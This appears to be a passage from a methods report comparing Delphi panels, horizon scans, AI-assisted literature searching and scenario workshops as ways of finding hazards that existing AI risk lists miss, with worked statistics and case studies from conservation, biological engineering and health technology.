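Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90% within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself. (A supplementary file gives the second threshold as 50%.) The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The consensus rule may partly explain this gap. When the median is 5, at least half the panel must have chosen 5, so the second condition is already nearly met, whereas the median can be 3 when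 hardly anyone chose 3.

The ranking also depends on what the experts are asked. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth by this measure and twentieth by severity. An internal team would therefore give it much lower priority if it relied on the severity ranking instead of the list of concerns.

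### Why the panel could not add a risk

The study had no open first round. The researchers fixed the 24 risks before recruiting anyone, and every round used the same list, so the earlier formula for expected harm had 24 terms throughout.

Saeri and colleagues used fixed categories because they wanted to compare risks with each other, which requires categories that are clearly separate and stay the same in every round. They were also already asking each expert many questions, about 240 for someone who claimed knowledge of eight risks, which was about the average. They say they chose this taxonomy partly because they needed confidence that "the full risk landscape was represented". That is a reasonable starting assumption when ranking risks, but not when searching for new ones, because the search is meant to find out whether any are missing.

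The repository's categories are so broad that a new hazard would usually fit into one of them, but it could still go unnoticed. The study does include fake nudes, the earlier example of a hazard that safety frameworks tend to omit. Its definition of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" lists "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" as an example, next to plagiarism and impersonation for money. An expert on bank fraud and an expert on sexual abuse would each have given the whole category a single score, so nobody could tell from the result what either thought about fake nudes.

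Even when a risk is on the list, the rating scales may not fit it, as happened with AI welfare. One of the 24 risks concerned the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and 48 experts said they knew about it. But the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, none of which could happen to an AI system. Experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it "where appropriate". The list of actors who might be vulnerable included only people and institutions.

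The written comments show that experts interpreted the question about AI welfare differently. One gave a probability of more than 99.999% that there is no risk, but thought that otherwise the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Another was mainly worried about people making bad decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems have welfare. A third considered developers vulnerable, because they would bear the responsibility for having created a conscious being. Averaging scores from people answering such different questions gives a number with no clear meaning. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts risks to animals for the same reason.

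The comments, rather than the scores, revealed this problem, and they revealed others too. One panellist asked for another category of actor to cover people such as a loan applicant whom a bank rejects because of a biased system. The list already included "affected stakeholders", which arguably covers the applicant, but the panellist evidently didn't think so. Other comments suggested that the "infrastructure provider" category wrongly combined suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power. Saeri and colleagues report this as a limitation. With an open first round, they could have corrected the category before anyone rated it.

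### Do risk specialists share the same blind spots?

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be those who worry about it most, and they may overestimate extreme outcomes as a group. Saeri and colleagues largely accept this. They write that self-nominated experts may be more concerned than others, and that each person rated only their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest. They also cite research in which subject specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. There was ample opportunity for self-selection, since only 163 of the 826 people invited through the two channels that the researchers could track completed the survey.

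In their defence, the researchers argue that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, and that the panel's judgements agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. The first point seems right, but the second is weak support, because estimates of 2% and 20% also agree to within an order of magnitude. The researchers say that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, but a tenfold error might change that conclusion.

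Neither point deals with blind spots that panel members share. Superforecasters might have produced better probabilities for the same 24 risks, but the hazards a panel overlooks depend more on who its members are than on how well they forecast. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The researchers suggest re-weighting future samples and repeating the survey as AI changes, which would improve the estimates but would not let panelists add risks to the list.

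### How consensus loses a rare insight

Even with an open first round, a panel can discard the hazard its organisers most wanted to hear about. Suppose a panel of 20 includes a psychiatric nurse who has seen several patients stop taking their medication after long conversations with a chatbot. When the organisers ask everyone to rate the severity of this hazard from 1 to 5, the nurse gives it a 5, and the other 19, who have never come across it, give it a 1.

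The median rating is 1, and 95% of the ratings are 1. These ratings meet both conditions of the rule that Saeri and colleagues used for vulnerability and responsibility, so if the organisers apply that rule, they will report a consensus that the hazard is negligible. If the 19 answer "don't know" instead, the hazard has only one rating, and Saeri and colleagues required at least ten before they considered a result stable.

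They did not apply the consensus rule to severity. They used the mean instead, which reflects minority views better. If the nurse gives catastrophe a 60% chance and the other 19 panelists give it none, the median is zero but the mean is 3%. However, the mean would also be 3% if all 20 had said 3%, so a reader needs to see the whole distribution to know that one person is alarmed.

Recruiting more panellists does not necessarily help. Suppose that one specialist in twenty knows about a certain hazard, the organisers choose panellists at random, and they keep an item only if at least a tenth of the panel names it in the open round. The chance that at least one of *n* panellists knows about the hazard is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The binomial distribution gives the chance that enough of them know about it for the item to be kept.

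| Size of panel | Chance that somebody names the hazard | Mentions needed | Chance that it stays on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 2 | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 6 | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 10 | 3% |

If most specialists don't believe in a hazard, a larger Delphi panel makes it almost certain both that someone will name it and that the organisers will discard it, because a larger panel more accurately reflects what specialists in general believe. That accuracy is what the organisers of a ranking exercise want, but someone looking for unlisted hazards should want the items at the bottom of the tally.

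Revision can add to the pressure. In the version of Delphi described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), people whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them. This can help the nurse, since a good explanation may persuade the others. But only people outside the middle half have to write one, and a busy person may find it easier to move towards the group.

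The simplest remedy is to leave hazards that only one panellist mentioned out of the vote. The organisers can list them separately, ask whoever raised each one how the harm would happen, and pass the plausible ones to someone who can investigate. A hospital could look for other patients who stopped their medication, which would give the developer better evidence than the opinions of 19 people who had never heard of the problem. It also helps to ask panellists to name hazards before showing them any list, and to ask again at the end what is missing. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw an incomplete list barely noticed the gaps, which suggests that the order matters.

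Organisers can also report dissent and the reasons for it, as Gordon and Helmer did when they printed the minority's arguments beside the majority's view. Saeri and colleagues let panellists read individual comments underneath an AI-written summary, so an unusual comment could still reach the rest of the panel. Their published selection of comments is less helpful for finding unusual views, because one criterion for including a comment was that it reflected a pattern among several experts.

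All this takes time, and most of the extra items will probably be false alarms. If each of 60 panellists makes two suggestions that nobody else makes, somebody has to check 120 items, some of them as far-fetched as telepathy. That time is easier to justify when a check is quick, such as an hour of testing a model, than when it requires a clinical study.

### Language models as panellists

Running a panel is slow and expensive, so *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses language models as the panellists and mediator. For questions about cyberattacks, five copies of a model act as different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy reads the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. The mediator summarises the answers anonymously, and each copy then revises its own answer.

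Such panels usually estimate quantities that can't be checked, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on quantities that can. They used three published tests of how well AI agents carry out cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's score, showed the simulated panel the others, and asked it to estimate the missing one. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When they also hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation turned negative on two of the three tests, so the models had been using those names.

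These are good results, but this part of the study used a single round, so it did not test whether feedback and revision help. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, using two rounds. In one, on how far AI helps people to write malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by only 5.0. The models differed more from people on distant forecasts. Their median estimate of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120.

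Lorenz and Fritz describe the method as a way to estimate specified quantities from supplied evidence. They mention earlier work in which AI helped identify risks in nuclear reactors, but their own tests all concern estimation. Their simulated specialists differed little from each other, which is a reason for caution about using such a panel to look for hazards. In a ransomware study, the estimates of different characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Changing the model made more difference than changing the character.

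The other is that they made the same mistake. According to the briefing on ransomware, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five panellists in each of the two simulated panels started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. The researchers found the error by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question, and got answers much closer to the human ones. People with different careers could also misread a briefing, but copies of one model are especially likely to misread it in the same way and to overlook the same hazard.

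Researchers could easily adapt the hidden-score test to measure how well a panel finds hazards. They could remove some entries from a long list of known hazards, show a panel the rest, and count how many of the missing ones it names. They could run the test with people, models and a mix of the two, provided the models had not seen the full list in training.

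## How does a horizon scan work, and how often have past scans been right?

In a horizon scan, participants propose the issues themselves, and an issue scores higher if few people know about it. Both features address a weakness of Delphi panels, which can easily end up ranking the issues already on the list and dropping any that only one member has noticed.

The best-documented horizon scan comes from conservation science. Since 2009, a group led by William Sutherland of Cambridge University has scanned every year for developments that could affect wildlife but that few conservationists have heard of.

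### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the latest scan in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues. They looked for issues that were largely unknown but might affect conservation within five to ten years. Besides doing their own research, they asked roughly 700 other people for ideas.

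This produced 96 suggestions. The organisers set aside six about changes in funding, which they considered out of scope, and merged duplicates, leaving 88. Each participant privately scored every suggestion from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact together. People tire when they score a long list, so the organisers sent it out in three different orders.

They then converted the scores to ranks, removed issues that too many participants had already heard of, and took 35 to a workshop in September 2025. Before the workshop, each participant investigated four or five issues submitted by others. Organisers of these scans usually give an issue to non-specialists, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions, and the specialists will speak up at the workshop anyway.

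*Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016), a review of how people forecast health technologies, gives some support for this. It cites a study of German and Austrian Delphi surveys in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who knew a little less. Optimism would be a drawback in a search for hazards.

At the workshop, the participants discussed each issue and then scored it again. The published list consisted of the 15 issues with the highest median ranks. One of them is the plastic fibre-optic cable that some drones in Ukraine trail, because the enemy can't jam a cable as it can a radio signal. Each drone typically leaves 5 to 20 kilometres of cable. There may be 2,900 kilometres of abandoned cable for every kilometre of front line, enough to kill birds, wild mammals and livestock. A conservation charity's list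 of threats might well include war and plastic waste, but neither entry would have led anyone to check for abandoned cable.

### Scoring what people don't know

Participants use one number to judge both how well known an issue is and how likely it is to have substantial effects, so the wording of the scale matters. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014), the lowest score, 1, meant that an issue was either well known, or poorly known but unlikely to have substantial environmental effects. The highest score, 1,000, meant that it was poorly known and likely to have substantial effects.

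The participants make this judgement as a whole, but it works roughly like a product. If *u* is how unfamiliar an issue is and *c* is how consequential it would be, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

score = 1000 × u × c

A well-known catastrophic issue (*u* = 0.1, *c* = 1) and an obscure, trivial one (*u* = 1, *c* = 0.1) both score 100, while an issue that is fairly obscure and fairly serious (0.7 for each) scores 490. A ranking by expected harm would put the catastrophic issue first. An AI developer could use the expected-harm ranking to decide which known hazards to work on and the horizon-scan ranking to decide which hazards to add to the list.

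People find it hard to give a low score to something they know is important. Organisers of these scans report that participants drift towards important issues that everyone already knows. They recommend firm chairing and asking each participant whether they had heard of each issue before. In the 2026 scan, an issue counted as too well known if more than 55% of the participants (at least 15 of the 26) had heard of it. Three issues failed this test.

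"Had you heard of this?" is a good question to ask scorers because the answer is a fact about them, which is harder to fudge than a judgement of novelty. But the answers show what the panel knows, which may differ from what the scan's users know. A panel of AI safety researchers might discard a hazard because most of them had heard of it, even though no developer had listed it. Comparing the suggestions with the developer's own list would be a better way to find unlisted hazards.

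The warning from the psychiatric nurse whose patients stopped taking their medication would probably do better in a horizon scan than in a Delphi panel, because it counts in a hazard's favour if the other 19 panellists haven't heard of it. Two or three of them would also look into it before the final vote. But the organisers choose by median rank, so the hazard would not be selected if most of the panel remained unconvinced.

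### A scan of biological engineering

Biological engineering, like AI, changes quickly and can be deliberately misused. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) applied the same procedure to it in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. Their 27 participants came from universities, industry, security and policy in the UK and the US. They looked up to 20 years ahead for issues that could affect society worldwide but were relatively unknown outside the field.

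| | Conservation, 2014 | Biological engineering, 2017 | Conservation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 27 | 26 |
| Issues scored in the first round | 81 | 70 | 88 |
| Issues discussed at the workshop | 43 | 34 | 35 |
| Issues published | 15 | 20 | 15 |

Wintle and colleagues asked participants to word their issues neither too broadly nor too narrowly. A broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many narrower ones, so it tends to score higher than any of them, but it is usually well known already and too vague to act on. The team therefore sent everyone an example worded at five levels and asked them to aim for level 3. Level 1 was research that people could use for good or harm. Level 3 was the changing regulation of "gain of function" experiments, which are one type of such research, and level 5 was a single symposium about a halt to them. The same advice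 would help anyone compiling a list of AI hazards, where "misuse" is a level 1 entry.

They also corrected for differences in how people use a scale. If a participant's scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a score of *x* becomes

z = (x − m) / s

If a generous scorer's scores average 800 with a standard deviation of 50, and a severe scorer's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200, then a 900 from the first and a 700 from the second both become 2, because each is two standard deviations above that scorer's average. Unlike the ranks in the conservation scans, these standardised scores preserve the size of the gap between one issue and the next.

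Before the low-scoring issues were dropped, any participant could ask to keep one for discussion. Participants saved two this way, and the organisers added another later. This step takes little effort and lets a lone specialist get an issue as far as the workshop despite a low average score.

Several of the 20 published issues concern crime or sabotage. One is that criminals might one day use engineered yeast to brew opiates locally. Researchers had already made such yeast, and although its yields were too low to be useful, a few stolen cells would be enough to start a new culture. Another issue is the security of automated laboratories that turn digital files into DNA. Someone could alter a file so that a researcher unknowingly makes a harmful organism, or hide a cyberattack in the DNA itself. Researchers at the University of Washington had already demonstrated a cyberattack of this kind,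 although they first had to plant a weakness in the software that read the DNA.

Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that information security is a well-recognised threat and that one might ask why it belongs in a horizon scan. They answer that automated biology creates new forms of the threat, an example of what an earlier section called a new route to a known harm. Gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, were also much discussed already, so the scan listed new methods of limiting their spread.

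The organisers expected five of the issues to become relevant within five years, ten within five to ten years, and five later. The first period has passed, but it would be hard to say which of the five predictions were right. "Human genome editing", for example, describes a field with benefits and dangers, so almost any news about it would seem to confirm the prediction. Wintle and colleagues call relevance "a subjective and fuzzy measure". Their scan is a useful demonstration of how to search for misuse, but it doesn't show how well such searches predict.

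### How the first conservation scan turned out

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) examined what had become of the 15 issues from the first conservation scan in 2009. They wrote a short review of each issue, counted how often scientific papers and news stories had mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored how its importance had changed.

| What happened by 2018 | Number of issues |
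|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five with widespread effects include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors, such as those in phones, to monitor the environment. When researchers surveyed 12 global conservation organisations in 2010, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics, 54% of synthetic meat and 31% of the mobile sensors. Microplastics were thus, in this report's terms, an unlisted hazard for most of these organisations, although somebody must have been writing about them for a participant to find them. Horizon scans rely on published work and personal contacts, so they are better at finding things known elsewhere than things nobody knows about.

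This is a good result, though the share of hits ranges from 33% if only widespread effects count to 73% if moderate effects count too. Sutherland and colleagues also judged their own scan, and they already knew what had happened. It is also unclear how much better they did than chance, because the amount written about an obscure topic may well grow over ten years whether or not a scan picks it.

A fairer test would compare the 15 chosen issues with the ones that the participants rejected. If a third of the rejected issues also had widespread effects, the scoring and the workshop were no better than choosing at random, but if hardly any did, the procedure worked. Reviewers would need the long list to run this test. A good example is a scan of research questions for Antarctica, which published all of the roughly 1,000 questions that scientists submitted, not just the 80 selected.

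### Scanning for new drugs

Health services scan for new drugs and devices so they can plan and budget for them. These scans provide a better test because researchers can list the drugs that turned out to matter and check how many the scanners had spotted.

*Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) tested England's National Horizon Scanning Centre against databases kept by the centre's users and by its partners abroad, which stood in for a list of the drugs that mattered. This method can't reveal a drug that everybody overlooked. If the centre and its partners read the same journals and exchange notes, they will tend to miss the same drugs, and the centre will look more thorough than it is.

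Another evaluation of the centre treated its predictions like the results of a medical test. The researchers compared the predictions with experts' opinions, given three to five years later, of how much difference each technology had made. The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that the experts judged important (its sensitivity) and passed over 73% of those they judged unimportant (its specificity). When the centre predicted that a technology would not matter, it was right 98% of the time.

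These figures are what one would get if 7 of 117 technologies proved important and the centre had picked out 5 of those 7, along with 30 of the other 110. In that case, 30 of its 35 warnings would have been false alarms. The 98% is only slightly higher than the 94% of technologies that a centre would have been right about if it never gave any warnings. The estimate of sensitivity is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36% to 92%, because so few technologies proved important.

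Scanners would probably miss a larger share of AI hazards than of new drugs. A new drug usually appears in patents and clinical trial registers years before doctors can prescribe it, so a scanner who checks the right registers will probably find it. Scanners have no similar register to check for hazards that arise from how people will come to rely on a chatbot.

Forecasts made further ahead are more like a search for AI hazards, but there is much less evidence on how accurate they are. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017) collected 896 predictions from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010, and judged 685 of them to be about health technologies. These were for 11.6 years ahead on average, and included vaccines against malaria, thought-controlled robots for personal healthcare, and an average lifespan of more than 100. At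 least half of the predicted dates have passed, so somebody could score those predictions, but Doos and colleagues only classified predictions and left their accuracy for later research.

Their earlier review of the same 15 studies found that 13 had consulted experts. When Doos and colleagues looked for evidence on whether health forecasts come true, their initial searches found only two studies. In one, cancer specialists were good at recognising new drugs that would make little difference, but missed 37% of those that needed official guidance. In the other, 5 of 20 predictions about four technologies were wrong.

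### What the scans never named

The review of the first conservation scan shows what happened to the issues on the list. It doesn't show how many important issues were missing from it. Two different fractions are involved:

share of warnings that were right = hits / (hits + false alarms)

share of important issues that were named = hits / (hits + misses)

Counting only widespread effects, five of the 15 issues in the first conservation scan became important. We don't know what share of all the issues that became important were on the list. Those five would be half of the total if ten little-known issues became important over the decade, but only a tenth if 50 did. This second share matters more to anyone worried about unlisted hazards.

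Sutherland and colleagues saw this problem early and suggested in the 2014 scan that horizon scanning could also be judged by whether the share of emerging issues that nobody identified falls. A reviewer could measure this by listing the issues that became important in the past decade, without looking at the old scans, and then checking each against the published lists and the longer lists of suggestions.

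Checking both would also show why a scan missed an issue. If a participant had suggested the issue and the others voted it down, the organisers should change the scoring. If nobody had suggested it, they need different participants. They could start by recruiting more people from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, since Sutherland and colleagues report only that more than 10% of the 700 people consulted for the 2026 scan came from elsewhere.

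Scanners often don't keep or publish the records needed for such a check. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) drew up a checklist of what a health scan should report and tried it on 17 reports by their own organisation, the Innovation Observatory, which is now the UK's national scanning centre. Only 38% of the reports gave the full search strategy, and 46% explained how the scanners had selected items. None had a protocol registered in advance, discussed missing data or said how certain the evidence was. The checklist now makes most of these items mandatory.

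### Did anyone act on the results?

A scan can identify the right hazard without leading to any action. The clearest case of influence in the conservation series concerns "sterile farming", which was on the 2012 list. Farmers who use this practice clear wildlife and vegetation from around their crops to prevent contamination. According to Sutherland and colleagues, the list helped to alert American regulators, who were working on new food safety rules, to the damage it could do to ecosystems. Their evidence is partly a personal communication, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Wintle and colleagues say that Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has also used the annual scans in its planning.

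Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news report on the latest scan, mentions earlier fears about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements partly prevented. A reviewer who looked only at fishing catches would call those fears a false alarm. Mongabay concludes that horizon scanning is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That's reasonable up to a point, but a scan that was usually wrong would waste resources on preparing for the wrong things.

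A scan is more useful when someone has asked for the results. The Innovation Observatory reports new treatments to NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which ones to use. Of 693 topics that entered NICE's process, 94% became priorities. By November 2021, 31% of those priorities had led to proposed or completed guidance and 39% were still in progress. Conservation scientists have no such arrangement for most of the issues on their annual list, so an audience has to be found for each one.

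### What software does

Much of the work in a scan is reading, and software now does some of it. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe two of the Innovation Observatory's programs in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*.

The first program, SCANAR, collects news. The user supplies a list of search queries, and the program sends each one to Google News, retrieves up to 100 articles per query and merges duplicates. It sorts the articles by their Google ranking and breaks ties in favour of those that several queries found. The program saves a lot of copying and pasting, but this order is an odd one for finding early signs, because an article about something new may match only one query and Google may rank it low.

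The second program, AIDOC, ranks the records the search found. The user marks at least three relevant records as examples. A neural network turns the text of every record into a list of numbers, which the program uses to calculate how similar each record is to the examples. It then moves the most similar records to the top. The user reads some of these, marks more examples and repeats the process. Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model votes on whether to include each record.

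In tests on past scans, AIDOC users could in theory have found 95% of the relevant records while reading about 65% fewer records overall, but only if they knew when they had reached 95%. With an automatic rule for deciding when to stop, they would have read only 20% fewer.

The 95% applies only to relevant records among those the search had already retrieved, not to the ones it missed. Keyword searches find only what somebody can already name. A person who searched the news for "chatbot" and "fraud" would not learn about patients who stop taking their medication. Sorting by similarity adds to the problem, because a new kind of hazard may not resemble any of the examples. Some information, such as a company's own records of complaints, isn't on the public web.

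One way around this is to search for consequences instead of causes. An Australian system that watches for animal and plant diseases searches for broad words such as "outbreak" and "dead" as well as the names of diseases, and registered users sort the results. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes at a British farm that had bought second-hand equipment from an infected farm in France. Further work showed that other farms closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used equipment on arrival. The search worked without anyone having to think of second-hand equipment beforehand. For AI, the equivalent would be to search for "chatbot" together with words such as "hospital", "coroner" or "lawsuit", and read the results.

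Language models can also suggest what to look for, though there is little published evidence on how well they do this, and it is dated. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 for early signs of disease outbreaks. Its suggestions were sensible but familiar, such as more people with fever in emergency departments and unusual deaths among birds. When they asked for signs that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, they got practically the same answer. Today's models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of what they would suggest now. Miles and colleagues recommend using such answers to start a discussion among experts, and asking the model to answer as different kinds of observer.

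AI can help find candidate issues faster than experts can assess them. The Publications Office of the EU's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) describes an AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources that found more than 8,000 research gaps, which a panel of experts then reduced to 127 questions. The aim was to set research priorities, but a scan for hazards would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The 26 participants in the latest conservation scan could each read and score 88 issues, but not 8,000. Most candidates would have to be discarded first, and if a program does this by keeping those similar to known hazards, it may discard the unfamiliar ones that the scan was meant to find.

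## What do scenario workshops add, and do language models help?

Horizon scanners need some existing sign of a hazard, such as a research paper, a news story or a colleague's remark. People in a scenario workshop start from a product or a trend and reason forward, so in principle they can identify a harm before any sign of it appears. They can also reach absurd conclusions, because they have little evidence to check their reasoning against.

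### Following consequences outward

The futures wheel makes a group think past the first thing that comes to mind. The organisers write a trend in the middle of a large sheet and ask what happens next if it comes true. Participants write their answers in a ring around the centre, ask the same question about each answer to get a second ring, and repeat this for a third. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, gave teams this task with the spread of companion chatbots at the centre. Two branches of such a wheel might run like this:

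| First-order consequence | Second-order consequence | Third-order consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people talk to the chatbot most evenings | They stop going to a weekly social club | The club closes, and members who never used the chatbot lose their company too |
| Users tell the chatbot things they tell nobody else | The company retires the model, and thousands of users lose their confidant on the same day | Crisis helplines get more calls than they can answer |

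The club members who suffer in the first branch aren't customers, so the company would never hear from them. In the second branch, every reply may have been kind and accurate, so testers who check replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. The first step in that branch, telling a chatbot a secret, isn't a harm and may be a relief, so a team asked only for risks might not have written it down. Govers and colleagues had their teams fill in the whole wheel first, then mark each entry as good, bad or neutral and propose remedies for the bad ones.

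If every entry had five consequences, the three rings of a complete wheel would hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 entries. Teams can follow only some of the branches, and they will probably choose the ones that are easiest to imagine.

Long chains are also less likely to reach their last step. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the last has a 12.5% chance of happening. The people who rated the teams' ideas seem to have noticed this. On average, they rated the chatbot's first-ring risks 3.69 out of 5 for plausibility and its third-ring risks 3.32. For the other product in the study, an AI system that helps allocate donor kidneys, the averages were 3.79 and 2.72, although the third ring held only six risks.

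The raters didn't think the distant risks made up for this by being more original. Novelty scores in the first and third rings were 1.83 and 1.80 out of 3 for the chatbot, and 1.93 and 1.84 for the kidney system. The raters also scored the distant risks as less specific to the product. Perhaps long chains of consequences tend to end in the same few outcomes, such as loneliness, unemployment and distrust, wherever they start.

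The original method lets participants add an entry only if everyone agrees that it is plausible, which is a poor rule for finding hazards. Suppose one member of a team of six proposes a hazard, and each of the other five has an independent 80% chance of finding it plausible. The chance that it is added to the wheel is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each has only a 50% chance, it is 3%. The psychiatric nurse in the earlier example would do no better under this rule than on a Delphi panel. A team looking for unlisted hazards could write the entry down anyway and note who doubted it.

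### One person, or one parameter, at a time

In empathy mapping, a team picks one person the product affects and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues asked each team to do this twice, once for someone the members could easily relate to and once for someone they couldn't. For a companion chatbot, the second person might be an 80-year-old widower whose daughter pays for the subscription and can read his conversations. A team that had been thinking about hackers might then notice that family members can also threaten a user's privacy.

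An empathy map contains only what the team imagines, and the widower might find most of it absurd. The ratings don't clearly favour this method either. For the chatbot, risks from empathy maps scored slightly higher for novelty than risks from free discussion (1.90 against 1.79 out of 3), but for the kidney system, they scored lower than risks from the futures wheel.

Guideword methods such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), introduced earlier, are more mechanical. A team applying the guidewords to the chatbot's memory might use "no" to imagine that the chatbot forgets a user's husband has died and asks how he is. With "more", they might imagine that it brings up a confession from two years ago, and with "other than", that it confuses two people who share an account.

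Ten parameters and seven guidewords produce 70 questions, most of them uninteresting, and a team can show that it asked them all. A futures wheel doesn't provide a comparable record. But the questions depend on which parameters the team chooses. The model's retirement would come up only if the team had included the service's availability as a parameter, and the overloaded helplines might not come up even then. This fits Suokas and Pyy's finding that formal hazard studies are weakest on management and the flow of information.

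### Why discussion loses ideas

Most of these exercises involve a group talking, which is an inefficient way to collect ideas. Only one person can speak at a time, so in an hour's discussion six people get an average of ten minutes each. While the others wait, they may forget their ideas or decide it is too late to raise them. Psychologists call this production blocking. People also keep ideas to themselves because they fear being judged, which is called evaluation apprehension.

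Govers and colleagues take both explanations from *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a 1987 paper by the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe. The experimenters measure the loss by comparing a group with the same number of people working alone. They merge the lists of those working alone and count duplicates once.

Fear of judgement is probably a bigger problem when people suggest hazards than when they suggest, say, advertising slogans. A junior employee who says the company's main product could hurt people is criticising the work of everyone else in the room.

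A simple remedy is to have everyone list their ideas alone before the discussion starts. Six people writing for ten minutes get as much time to express their ideas as they would in an hour of conversation, and if the organiser reads the lists out without names, nobody has to defend a strange suggestion. Delphi panels and horizon scans already begin this way. The discussion afterwards is still useful because people who write alone can't build on each other's ideas.

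Separate lists also let an organiser count how many hazards appear on more than one list and use that count to make the kind of capture-recapture estimate described earlier. If participants talk before writing their lists, the overlap mostly reflects their conversation.

Govers and colleagues limited their teams to four to seven people, partly because production blocking gets worse in larger groups. But the teams still worked by talking, while one member took notes on a shared digital board. So the study compares ways of organising a discussion and doesn't test whether writing ideas down first would have been better.

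### A day in Ottawa

Governments use scenario workshops too. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

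The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. They distinguished five rates of progress, two levels of human control over the systems, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios:

- Progress stalls, but AI becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- AI keeps improving quickly without matching people at everything, and societies come to depend on it.
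- Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligent system.
- A single company or state controls one.
- Nobody can control a superintelligent system.

The report's summary lists six dangers: attacks by malicious users, national decline from adopting AI too slowly, gradual displacement of people from decisions if adoption goes too far, war between AI powers, tyranny by whoever controls the best system, and a rogue superintelligence. All six were already familiar, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite earlier work on several of them, including gradual displacement and the seizure of power with AI's help. Two years before the workshop, the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) warned of people deliberately using AI to inflict harm and of unexpected leaps in capability.

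The scenarios came from a background paper that participants received in advance, so the discussion started from existing ideas. The summary draws on both the discussion and earlier literature, which makes it hard to tell what participants contributed. Judging by the summary and the scenarios, the exercise reworked known dangers rather than finding new ones.

Some details are less predictable for a national security workshop. One recommendation, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota attribute to participants, lists personal companionship alongside nuclear missile launch and critical infrastructure as an area where governments may need to limit the use of AI.

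The day could be worthwhile even though it found little that was new, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota wanted officials to ask "What if they occurred?" about developments that seem extreme, and to see whether their plans would cope. For example, an official who has known for years that AI could help attackers may still discover in a workshop that nobody is responsible for responding. Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight organisation that provided facilitators for two of the discussion groups, takes a similar view of its own work. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

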